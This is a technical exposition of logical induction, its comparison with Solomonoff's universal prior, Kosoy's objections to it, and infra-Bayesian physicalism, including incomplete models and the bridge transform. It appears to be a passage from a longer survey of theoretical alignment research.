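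A separating list marks every program yes or no, with yes for every program that halts and outputs 1 and no for every program that halts and outputs 0. It may mark all other programs either way. No program can compute such a list. If one could, we could write a program that looks up its own mark, outputs 0 if the mark is yes and outputs 1 if the mark is no, so its mark would be wrong either way. A complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic would give us a separating list, because the axioms prove the output of every program that halts.

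Suppose that M gave the separating lists a total weight of 0.10. Then some finite set of beginnings, all of the same length, covers every separating list and has a total weight of at most 0.12. We write these beginnings into a program. To mark the n-th program, it approximates M from below on longer and longer strings that extend these beginnings, until it has found a weight of 0.08. It then gives a mark that has at least half of this weight, which is at least 0.04. If this mark were wrong, at least 0.04 of the total of 0.12 would belong to lists that fail to separate. That would leave at most 0.08 for the separating lists, but they have 0.10. The program therefore never gives a wrong mark, so it computes a separating list, which is impossible. So M gives weight zero to the separating lists, and also to the complete extensions of arithmetic.

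### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi) = 0.5$, anyone may buy or sell shares in φ for 50 cents each on day n. The criterion uses three further notions:

- **A deductive process** is a computable list of sentences that grows from day to day. The standard example lists, on day n, every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
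- **A plausible world** on day n is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the list so far.
- **A trader** is a rule that issues orders to buy and sell shares each day, and the size of each order may depend on the prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to produce its orders for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

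We can value a trader's cash and shares in every plausible world. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values

$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ plausible on day }n\Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. Here $T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})$ is the trade on day i, including the cash paid or received, and $\mathbb{W}$ values it in one world. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

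Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never risks more than $5. From then on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end and exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader who buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

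The logical induction criterion weakens the condition in the Dutch book argument, an old argument for probability theory. If someone's probabilities break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that they will accept and are certain to lose. A bookmaker can do this to anyone who doesn't know some logical fact, so only someone who knows all the consequences of the axioms is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no bookmaker with polynomial time can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited amount.

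### How the algorithm sets prices

Their main theorem is that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor. The algorithm that proves it has three parts.

**Defeating a single trader.** The algorithm must choose prices that depend on a trader's orders, which themselves depend on the prices. This circularity can leave the algorithm with no price that stops the trader from profiting. For example, take a sentence that says its own price today is below 50 cents, and a trader who buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise. The trader profits at any price, because the sentence is true if the price is below 50 cents and false otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to vary continuously with prices, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

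The general argument uses a map from prices to prices. The map raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, so it can't gain in any world. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices so close to the fixed point that the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day n, which adds up to less than $1 over all days.

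For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy that scales down its orders so it can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so for some b the copy trades exactly as the original does.

The algorithm lists all efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit, then combines copies of them into one large trader. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight $2^{-k-b}$. On day n the large trader includes only the first n traders, so the sum is computable. Because all the copies together can lose at most $2, the large trader's gains grow without limit if any copy's do. Each day the algorithm sets prices that keep the large trader's total gains below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

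Garrabrant and colleagues call this a Solomonoff-style approach, since it mixes everything on a computable list with weights that shrink along the list. But this mixture contains traders, which need not predict anything, whereas each hypothesis in M predicts the whole sequence. For example, one trader buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the other. It profits from any price difference, whatever φ means, so the market has to remove the difference.

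The same reasoning gives many other results. The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limit prices, written $\mathbb{P}_\infty$, satisfy all the rules of probability.

A logical inductor also learns patterns before proofs are available. Take a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and suppose the axioms can't prove this in general. For each input n, the sentence "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down and has a proof, but the proof may be extremely long. Even so, the price of the n-th sentence on day n tends to $1. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "the n-th digit of π is a 7" on day n tends to 10 cents.

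### Beliefs about sentences that no proof settles

If the axioms don't refute φ, then $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi) > 0$, and if they don't prove φ, then $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi) < 1$. Garrabrant and colleagues call this non-dogmatism. The proof of the first claim uses a trader with $1 who buys a share in φ when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. If the price tended to zero, the trader would buy more and more shares, and since the axioms never refute φ, each share would always be worth $1 in some plausible world.

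The result applies only to the limit. We could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor, because errors on finitely many days can't give a trader unlimited profit.

Non-dogmatism keeps the limit price of a sentence below $1 if the axioms don't prove it, even if the sentence is true. An example is "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of Peano arithmetic". If the axioms are consistent, they prove every instance of this sentence, for 0, for 1 and so on, so the limit price of each instance is $1. But by Gödel's theorem they don't prove the general sentence, so its limit price stays below $1.

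An older approach by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir requires the probability of a general sentence to equal the limit of the probabilities that its first n instances all hold. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that no probability function meeting their conditions is definable in arithmetic, let alone computable, and attributes this to the limit requirement. $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ is definable in arithmetic because computable prices converge to it, so it must violate the requirement for some sentence. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* concludes that we still don't know how to define a computable probability function that learns logically. Logical induction doesn't rely on a single function. It computes new prices each day, which may contradict each other, and these converge to a coherent limit that isn't computable.

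Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger form of non-dogmatism for infinite sets of sentences. If a program can list the sentences and they are consistent with the starting theory, there is some ε > 0 such that the probability that the first n all hold is at least ε for every n. So if the axioms of set theory are consistent with the starting theory, $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ can't give each one an independent probability of one half, because the probability that all of them hold would then be zero. Similarly, a logical inductor that starts from pure logic gives positive probability to the axioms of Peano arithmetic all being true, if they are consistent.

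The probability also has a lower bound that depends on how simple the sentence is. If the starting theory doesn't refute φ, then

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi) \ge C\,2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$$

where C is a fixed positive constant. The prefix complexity κ(φ) is the length of the shortest beginning of an input that makes the universal machine print φ, and differs only slightly in definition from K. There is a matching upper bound, $1 - C\,2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$, for sentences that the theory doesn't prove. So if 20 bits of input are enough to specify an unrefuted sentence, its limit price is at least about a millionth of C. These Occam bounds are the closest counterpart in logical induction to the weighting by program length in M.

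### The limit prices dominate M

To compare $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ with M, we need $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ to assign probabilities to strings of bits. Garrabrant and colleagues add new atomic sentences $b_1, b_2, b_3, \ldots$ to the language, about which the axioms state nothing, and read $b_i$ as "the i-th bit is 1". The probability of the string 110 is then the limit price of one compound sentence:

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(110) := \mathbb{P}_\infty(\text{“}b_1\wedge b_2\wedge\neg b_3\text{”})$$

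Their Theorem 4.6.5 applies to any universal semimeasure M. There is a constant C > 0 such that for every finite string σ

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma) > C\cdot M(\sigma)$$

The proof again uses a trader. If the theorem were false, then for any factor, some string's limit price would be smaller than M's weight for it by more than that factor. The trader buys shares in a string whenever the price is less than a twentieth of M's weight. It can't compute M, but M is lower semicomputable, so the trader can use an estimate that rises over time and never exceeds the true value.

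Averaged over all bit sequences using M's weights, the shares bought with each dollar are worth at least $20. So once the trader has spent 50 cents, its shares are worth at least $10 on average. The weights add up to at most 1, so in at least one sequence the shares are worth $10 or more, and the trader has gained at least $9. Since the axioms don't constrain the new sentences, no proof ever rules out that sequence. The same method works for any target in place of $9, and the trader still never spends more than $1. Garrabrant and colleagues then use a lemma about families of such traders to derive a contradiction with the logical induction criterion.

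The theorem is about the same M that Solomonoff used for prediction. It holds for every logical inductor and every universal machine, although the constant C varies with them. *Logical Induction* therefore passes the first two of the three tests for a shared reference point, because it uses the same formal object and proves theorems about it.

Domination also gives an error bound. Suppose we use $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ to predict the bits of a sequence that a 1,000-bit program generates. M's total log-loss on this sequence is at most about 1,000 bits, and since $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ is never smaller than C times M, its loss is at most $\log_2(1/C)$ bits more. So $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ learns every computable sequence, as M does. The limit prices are also coherent, so the probabilities of σ0 and σ1 add up exactly to that of σ, with no leak.

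### M does not dominate the limit prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove the opposite comparison false, in their Theorem 4.6.6. For every constant C, however large, there is a string σ with

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma) > C\cdot M(\sigma)$$

The proof uses the separating lists again, with $b_i$ standing for "the list marks program i yes". A program can run all programs in parallel and, whenever program i halts, write down $b_i$ if it output 1 and "not $b_i$" if it output 0. The resulting set of sentences is consistent, so by the stronger form of non-dogmatism $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ gives the separating lists a positive probability ε. If M dominated $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ with some constant c, M would give them at least cε, but M gives them zero.

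$\mathbb{P}_\infty$ is therefore strictly better than M in this sense. Because it incorporates arithmetic, it assigns positive probability to the set of sequences consistent with everything a particular computation will ever output, even though no program can generate any sequence in that set.

This theorem also implies that no algorithm can approximate $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ from below. If one could, $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ would be one of the semimeasures in the mixture that defines M, so M would dominate it, which contradicts the theorem. The grades of computability from the first section apply as follows.

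| Object | Grade |
|---|---|
| Price of a sentence on day n | Computable |
| M's weight for a string | Lower semicomputable |
| M's probability for the next bit | Limit-computable |
| Limit price of a string | Limit-computable, and not lower semicomputable |

The limit prices are thus no easier to compute than M's predictions. Logical induction's advantage, shown in the first row, is that several of its theorems, such as the one about the slow program, describe the price of the n-th sentence on day n, which a computer can calculate. Solomonoff's theorem describes only M's exact predictions, which a computer can approximate but without knowing how large the error is.

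The two domination theorems, however, hold only in the limit, and daily prices can't have the same property. Daily prices are a computable predictor, and for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it never learns. Suppose that each day the inductor prices the next bit, and then the deductive process reveals that the bit is whichever value had the lower price. The sequence is computable, so $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ learns it, but the daily prices are wrong or undecided about every bit. This doesn't contradict the logical induction criterion, because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. The trader can see which value is cheaper, but it can't switch abruptly from one value to the other at 50 cents. If the prices stay close enough to 50 cents, as they can for the sentence about its own price, the trader's gains remain limited.

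### Error bounds for the daily prices

Solomonoff's theorem bounds M's total error on a given source over all time by a fixed number. No comparable bound holds for the daily prices of a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem φ, the number of days until the price of φ stays above 99 cents, or above any other threshold below $1.

If there were such a function, we could decide whether any sentence φ is provable by running two searches in parallel. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a threshold and a day on which φ's price is not above that threshold, although the function implies that it would be if φ were a theorem. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, non-dogmatism keeps its limit price below $1, so the second search succeeds. But no algorithm can decide provability in arithmetic, so no such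 function exists, and a logical inductor's speed of learning is uncomputable.

Delay widens the difference. A Solomonoff predictor sees each bit before it predicts the next one, so every error adds to its loss. A trader with $1 that buys a share in an underpriced theorem has to wait for the proof, which may take a million days. Until then, it can't afford to bet against the other errors it finds, so its total profit can be small even if prices are wrong on very many days.

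The algorithm above does give a finite bound on each trader's profit. The large trader gains less than $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, so the copy of trader k with budget b gains at most $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars. For the twentieth trader with a budget of $1, this is about $6.3 million, whereas M's total log-loss exceeds that of a hypothesis of complexity 20 by only about 20 bits. The bounds differ this much because the log-loss bound depends on the logarithm of a hypothesis's weight, while the profit bound depends on the inverse of a trader's weight.

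More recent work recovers explicit bounds by returning to Solomonoff's setting. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies predictors with access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the likely output of programs, including programs that use the same oracle. The oracle may answer at random in borderline cases where a fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. With such an oracle, there is a predictor that dominates a class of hypotheses that can use the predictor's own forecasts. For example, a hypothesis might copy most of the forecasts and change a few.

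This resembles a trader who sees the market price and bets against it, and Kusum translates betting strategies into hypotheses of this kind. By domination, the predictor's total log-loss on any sequence exceeds that of such a hypothesis by at most the length in bits of the shortest description of the changes, plus a constant.

From this Kusum proves a form of calibration, meaning that events with a forecast of about 30% happen about 30% of the time. If forecasts are grouped smoothly by size, the average difference between forecasts and outcomes in a group tends to zero on every sequence, provided the group keeps growing. For logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this average converges to zero only if the answers arrive soon enough. Without that condition, their theorem guarantees that the average comes close to zero again and again, but not that it stays there. Much of the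 gap between the two results comes from the setting, since Kusum's predictor sees each outcome before its next forecast and a logical inductor may wait a very long time for a proof. The oracle is also uncomputable, while a logical inductor's prices are computable.

Kusum borrows from *Logical Induction* the function that groups forecasts by size, and proves a stronger counterpart of that paper's calibration theorem for a relative of M. Of the results here, this comes closest to carrying over between research programs, but the proof relies on domination and uses no theorem about logical inductors.

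### Kosoy's objections

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy compares logical induction with the theory she would like to have and makes four objections.

First, logical induction is only about beliefs. Kosoy wants a guarantee about how well an agent achieves its goals in the outside world, whereas logical induction guarantees that nobody can exploit its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge the gap. Their algorithm has no way to concentrate on a question that matters for a decision, such as Goldbach's conjecture. They only speculate that an agent with limited resources might consult a partly trained inductor to find out which other facts are relevant.

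*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, brings up logical induction in connection with FairBot, a program that decides to cooperate with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. A version with a limited budget for proof search either finds the proof in time or doesn't, and the survey suggests logical induction as one way to assign something like a probability in between. This is a use for logical induction's prices, but it isn't yet the kind of guarantee that Kosoy asks for.

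Kosoy's second objection is that the guarantees are asymptotic and give no useful rate of learning. A logical inductor learns from a fixed sequence of theorems that it doesn't choose, which she considers "bound to be astronomically inefficient". The result about uncomputable rates makes this objection hard to answer, because it applies to any logical inductor for arithmetic. Getting a computable rate for every theorem would require covering fewer sentences or giving up non-dogmatism.

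Third, logical induction in its present form does not take computational efficiency into account, and Kosoy ultimately wants models that a computer could run. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time of their own algorithm as abysmal. They point out that the framework can be adjusted, for example by admitting only traders that run in linear time, which would give a faster but less capable inductor. Simulating the traders would then take less computation, but the algorithm would still find its prices by brute-force search. They also compare their algorithm with Solomonoff induction, which is impractical too but has the same basic design as the ensemble methods of modern statistics, which consult many experts and reward the accurate ones. They hope logical induction will inspire practical methods in the same way, but that is a different benefit from the one Kosoy wants.

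Her fourth objection is that a logical inductor doesn't use what it has learned to improve its own learning process. Logical inductors have accurate beliefs about their own current prices, and in most cases they trust their future prices more than their present ones. But the algorithm above fixes the list of traders and their weights from the start, so nothing the market learns can change them.

Kosoy instead proposes what she calls a metacognitive agent. Besides its actions and observations, this agent has an internal channel through which it can run any program and see the output. It forms beliefs about computations the same way it forms beliefs about the world, and it decides which programs are worth running. She thinks logical induction may still have a useful role in this framework.

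Even a small agent can hold the hypothesis that the outside world is a sample from Solomonoff's prior, because the hypothesis is short. But working out what it predicts requires the outputs of programs that the agent hasn't run. If the world is computable, the agent can describe it exactly and be uncertain only about computations.

Kosoy suggests finite automata, very simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, as a possible starting point. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton if they can run it on inputs of their choice and receive a counterexample whenever they guess wrong. The number of questions they need grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton. Logical induction lacks this kind of rate, but it covers a far larger class of computations. In 2023 Kosoy presented the extension to richer classes as a direction for research.

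## What does infra-Bayesian physicalism keep from AIXI, and what does it replace?

AIXI assumes that the true environment is among its hypotheses and that the agent is separate from that environment. No real agent can meet either assumption, and Vanessa Kosoy drops them one at a time. Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she developed with Alexander Appel, also removes the boundary between the agent and its environment.

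### Patterns in data that no hypothesis fits

In some bit sequences, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits may be anything. A child would soon learn to predict the even-numbered bits, but a Bayesian predictor may not.

Suppose the predictor has two hypotheses. Under hypothesis A, the odd bits are fair coin tosses and each even bit repeats the one before. Under hypothesis B, every bit is 1 with probability 95%, whatever came before. In the actual sequence, each even bit does repeat the one before, and 95 of the first 100 odd bits are ones. Over the first 200 bits, A loses one bit of log-loss on each odd bit and none on the even bits, for a total of 100 bits. B loses only about 57 bits, because its 95% matches the frequency of ones. B's weight relative to A has therefore grown by a factor of about $2^{43}$, and the predictor now follows B. Each time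 an odd bit is 0, the predictor is 95% sure that the next bit will be 1, but the next bit is always 0.

We could fix this by adding a third hypothesis with the right rule and the right frequencies, but the next sequence may have odd bits that don't fit any hypothesis on the longer list either. In another AXRP interview, Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy argues that if no hypothesis matches the odd bits, a Bayesian predictor can fail to learn the even bits too, although they follow a simple rule.

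The universal prior M covers every computable source, so it can have this problem only if the odd bits come from an uncomputable one. That case matters in practice, for example when a program learns to label pictures of handwritten letters. The program sees a picture, then its label, then another picture, and the labels may follow a simple rule even if no computable process generates the pictures. Hutter had asked whether M would learn such a rule. Experts tried and failed to answer this for six years, until *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) showed that the answer depends on the leak in M.

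We can repair the leak by rescaling M's two predictions at each step so that they add up to 1:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

If a computable rule correctly predicts infinitely many bits of a sequence and abstains on the rest, then the probability that $M_{\text{norm}}$ gives to the correct bit tends to 1 on the bits the rule predicts, whatever the other bits are.

To see why, consider all the programs that print the sequence correctly up to some point and then break the rule. Since the rule is computable, we can stop each of these programs at its first mistake, so that it prints a finite string x and halts. The total weight of these programs is therefore at most a constant times $2^{-K(x)}$. Correcting the last bit of x gives a prefix of the sequence and changes K(x) by at most a constant. But by a theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, $2^{-K(x)}$ becomes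 negligible compared with M(x) along the prefixes x of any infinite sequence, roughly because a program that prints x and halts also has to specify where to stop. The wrong bit therefore gets almost none of the weight.

Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence on which M, without the rescaling, fails to predict the even bits. They choose a number n and build a string one bit at a time. Whenever the rising estimate of M's weight for one continuation passes $2^{-n}$, they append the opposite bit. Each step discards more than $2^{-n}$ of weight, so the process ends, and both continuations of the final string have weight at most $2^{-n}$. But the string itself has weight at least about $2^{-K(n)}$, since a program needs only n to carry out this procedure. For n = 100, K(n) is about 14 bits plus a constant, so M gives 0 and 1 together a probability of around $2^{-85}$, up to a constant factor.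 Nearly all the weight belongs to programs that print nothing more. Joining such strings together and writing every bit twice produces a sequence that obeys the rule, but on which M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1.

Even here, M eventually gives the correct bit more weight than the wrong one, so guessing the likelier bit will succeed. Kosoy's objection to Bayesian updating is therefore weaker against Solomonoff induction than against a short list of hypotheses. However, the theorem covers only rules that are never wrong, and it gives no rate of convergence. Whether $M_{\text{norm}}$ also learns a rule such as "each even bit repeats the last one with probability 90%" was left open.

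### Incomplete models

We can make the partial rule itself a hypothesis instead of relying on a rich enough prior. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The rule about even bits corresponds to the set of all distributions under which each even bit is certain to repeat the one before. This set allows any behaviour of the odd bits and assigns no probabilities to them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

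Incomplete models can also express rules about probabilities. Suppose there are three possible observations, and a faulty sensor replaces the true one with one chosen uniformly at random 30% of the time. Each observation then has a probability of at least 10%, whatever process produces the true observations. The set of all distributions with this property is an incomplete model.

By Kosoy's theorem, any countable list of incomplete models has a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that contains the distribution generating the data. This holds even if an adversary chooses the distribution and reacts to the forecasts. This guarantee is weaker than the one a Bayesian predictor has when one of its hypotheses is true, because the forecasts become reliable only over a stretch of the future whose length we choose beforehand.

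The proof adapts the method of logical induction. The market becomes a forecaster, and the traders become gamblers who bet against its forecasts with limited budgets. For each incomplete model, there are gamblers whose bets make money if the model is true and the forecasts don't fit it. As before, a fixed-point theorem limits what any one gambler can win. If the forecasts stayed away from a true model, its gamblers would win without limit, so the forecasts must converge to it. Kosoy notes that, unlike in logical induction, her forecaster predicts sequences of observations instead of pricing logical sentences, the observations may be random, and each forecast is a probability distribution over whole infinite sequences.

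A proof method clearly moved from one research program to another here, but Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior play no part in it. The theorem applies to any countable list of models, without favoring simple ones, and does not establish that the forecaster is computable.

More recent work brings the universal prior back in. Kusum, whose predictor uses a reflective oracle, considers incomplete models that give a lower and an upper limit for the probability that the next bit is 1, where both limits are computable from the bits so far. Let $d_t$ be the distance by which the forecast at step t falls outside these limits. If the true probabilities always lie within them, then

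$$2\,\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\Big] \le \big(K(l,u)+C\big)\ln 2$$

where K(l,u) is the length of the shortest program that computes the limits, and C is a constant. The bound has the same form as Solomonoff's theorem. If K(l,u) + C is 1,000, the expected number of steps at which the forecast misses by more than 0.1 is at most about 35,000.

The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that copies its forecasts but moves any forecast outside the limits to the nearest one inside them. This hypothesis belongs to the class that the predictor dominates. Moving a forecast inside the limits always improves its expected log-loss, and domination bounds the hypothesis's total advantage, so the predictor's forecasts can't stay far outside the limits for long. The same bound settles the question about rules with probabilities for this predictor, but not for $M_{\text{norm}}$.

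Domination, the main tool for proving things about M, thus establishes for a relative of M what Kosoy had proved using gamblers. This result comes close to passing the third test for a shared reference point, that results carry over. However, it covers only prediction, and an agent must also choose actions.

### Planning for the worst case

An infra-Bayesian agent evaluates a plan by its lowest expected reward over all the distributions in the set. Suppose the agent can have either 40 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if the next bit is 1, and its hypothesis allows any probability of a 1 from 30% to 70%. The ticket's lowest expected value is 30 cents, so the agent takes the cash. A Bayesian agent that averaged over the set might arrive at 50% and take the ticket.

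The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the plan with the highest guaranteed expected reward, and doesn't predict that the probability is 30%. If the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least the amount it calculated. An average gives no such guarantee, because the true distribution may be far from it.

Economists and decision theorists were already working with sets of distributions. Kosoy told Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had published a rule equivalent to hers for updating such sets on new evidence. She claims to have added a new mathematical language for the rule and combined the rule with reinforcement learning, including bounds on regret. She also applies the theory to situations where something in the environment has predicted the agent's choice. Realizability fails in these situations because no agent can simulate a world that contains an exact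 simulation of the agent itself.

### The cost of bridge rules

An infra-Bayesian agent can still be Cartesian, in which case its hypotheses need bridge rules. If the agent sees through a camera, these rules specify where the camera is and how the state of the universe determines the value of each pixel. Kosoy thinks the rules probably take more bits to describe than the laws of physics. That would undermine the reason for favouring short hypotheses, which is that we expect the world to obey simple laws.

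Her main example is a towel thrown over the camera, which turns every pixel black. The agent may consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and then the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes. A physicist would dismiss this, since one camera has no special role in the universe. But "all pixels are black" is a very short description in terms of the agent's observations. If the exception adds 20 bits to the program, the hypothesis gets about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. If the exception were described as a change in the laws of physics, it would also have to pick out this particular camera, which would take many more bits.

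Cartesian agents also have difficulty with theories about origins. Evolution is credible partly because it explains why we exist, and it lets us predict, for example, that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics. A Cartesian hypothesis begins with the agent's first observation, so it cannot explain why the agent exists.

If bridge rules take 1,000 bits, Solomonoff's bound limits M's loss to about 1,000 bits more than that of a predictor that knew them from the start. There is no such general bound for agents that act. Russo and Van Roy showed that in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown rewards, regret grows only with the square root of the information to be learned. However, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives a counterexample to a similar bound for environments with more structure.

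The agent enters bits into a terminal, one per step. If the first n bits match a secret password, it reaches a state that gives a reward and can stay there indefinitely. Otherwise the terminal clears and the agent starts again. Nothing here is irreversible, and the environment is simple, because describing it takes only the n bits of the password plus a constant. But a wrong attempt rules out only one password. With 20 bits, there are about a million passwords, so the agent needs around 524,000 attempts on average, or 10 million steps. With 40 bits, it needs about a million times as many attempts. A predictor that watched someone else enter a 20-bit password over and over would lose only about 20 bits in learning it.

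The example shows that a short description does not guarantee fast learning, but it doesn't show that bridge rules are slow to learn. A password stays hidden until the agent guesses all of it, whereas each camera image gives some evidence about how the camera works. The towel and the problem of origins are better arguments against bridge rules, because both concern what the agent believes before it has the relevant data.

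### Computational worlds and physical states

A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from no particular point of view. The agent, which knows its own source code, then works out where in that universe the code is running and on what inputs. If the code is running on certain observations, the agent expects to make those observations. The difficulty is defining what it means for a universe to run a program.

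The formalism starts from a set of computational worlds and a set of physical states. A **computational world** assigns an output to every program on a list. For example, a program that adds 2 and 2 outputs 4 in one computational world and 5 in another. Only one computational world is correct, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't fully know which. Programs that never halt also receive an output, which is harmless because nobody will ever see evidence about it. A **physical state** is a complete history of the universe, expressed in whatever terms the hypothesis uses, such as atoms, quantum fields or tennis balls.

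Each hypothesis has its own set of physical states, but all hypotheses use the same computational worlds. A hypothesis is a joint belief, represented by a convex set of distributions over pairs of a computational world and a physical state. The belief has to be joint because physical objects carry out computations. If a computer on my desk is running a program and I don't know its output, I also don't know what number will appear on the screen, but I know the two will match.

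For technical reasons, the weights in a distribution may add up to less than 1, and for every distribution in the set, the set contains all smaller ones. The agent minimizes loss, whereas AIXI maximizes reward, so the agent plans for the worst case by considering the highest expected loss under any distribution in the set.

### The bridge transform

Given a hypothesis, the bridge transform determines which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical state would have been different had the program's output been different.

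The transform adds a third item to each pair of computational world y and physical state x. This is a set α of computational worlds, which represents what the physical state leaves open about computation. If α contains only y, the physical state settles the output of every program. If α contains every computational world, the physical state settles nothing. A distribution over such triples belongs to the result if it meets two conditions:

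1. The set α always contains the actual computational world y.
2. Suppose we replace each y by another computational world, using any fixed scheme of replacement, and delete the cases in which the new world lies outside α. If we then ignore α, what remains must belong to the original hypothesis.

Suppose a program can output 0, 1 or 2, which gives three computational worlds. The hypothesis says that a lamp is on if the output is 0 and off otherwise, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. Suppose the output is 1, so the lamp is off, and we try α = {0, 1, 2}. Replacing 1 by 0 gives an output of 0 with the lamp off, which the hypothesis excludes, so this α fails. Now suppose we try α = {1, 2}. Replacing 1 by 2 gives an output of 2 with the lamp off, which is allowed. Replacing 1 by 0 leads outside α, so we delete that case, and this α passes because no remaining case violates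 the hypothesis.

| Output | Lamp | Largest α that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | On | {0} |
| 1 | Off | {1, 2} |
| 2 | Off | {1, 2} |

A dark lamp rules out an output of 0 but leaves both 1 and 2 possible, so this universe carries out only part of the computation.

The transform also handles chance. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a screen shows the output with probability 70% and stays blank otherwise. Both outputs lead to the same physical state, a blank screen, 30% of the time, so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 70%.

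The agent finds itself by applying the transform to its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and actions and outputs the next action. In the example Kosoy gives Filan, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if the universe would look different had the agent's program responded to a red room by lifting its left hand instead of its right. This procedure replaces bridge rules, so the hypothesis contains none.

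In this theory, it matters whether the universe runs the agent's program on a given history, but not how many copies of the agent there are. Kosoy defends this with the example of two servers running the same AI. They seem to be two copies if they are in separate rooms, but it is less clear how many copies there are if the servers stand side by side, or if one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors.

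Choosing a policy requires one more restriction. Someone could run the agent's program with false memories, and an agent that took responsibility for its actions in that situation could never trust its memory enough to learn. The agent therefore takes responsibility for its output on a history only if the universe also ran the program on every earlier stage of that history.

### Why a single probability distribution is not enough

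The bridge transform gives useless answers for ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, because it counts every program whose output the agent knows as running. Suppose the universe contains only a rock, and the agent is sure that a certain program outputs 0. To conclude that the rock may not be running the program, the agent needs α = {0, 1}. But replacing 0 by 1 gives an output to which the hypothesis assigns zero probability, so α can contain only 0, and the rock counts as running the program.

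Ordinary uncertainty doesn't help much. Suppose the agent gives each output a probability of one half, and we try α = {0, 1} in every case. Replacing both outputs by 0 puts all the weight on 0, but the hypothesis allows at most one half on 0. No distribution with a total weight of 1 can give any weight to α = {0, 1}. With Knightian uncertainty, the hypothesis contains one distribution that puts all its weight on 0 and another that puts all its weight on 1. Every replacement then stays within the hypothesis, so the agent can conclude that the rock may not be running the program.

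The agent needs Knightian uncertainty about its own actions for a similar reason. To evaluate an action, it keeps only the distributions that give the alternatives no weight. Suppose a single distribution gives 99% to going left, with a loss of 10, and 1% to going right, with a loss of 100. Keeping only the part where the agent goes left gives an expected loss of 9.9, and keeping only the part where it goes right gives 1. The missing weight counts as zero loss, so going right looks better because the agent was unlikely to do it. If the set contains, for each action, a distribution that gives that action full weight, the agent correctly compares 10 with 100. The five-and-ten problem also shows how an agent that predicts its own choices can misjudge the alternatives.

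### What remains of algorithmic information theory

| | AIXI | Physicalist agent |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis describes | How actions lead to observations | The outputs of programs and the state of the universe |
| Uncertainty within a hypothesis | One probability distribution | A convex set of distributions |
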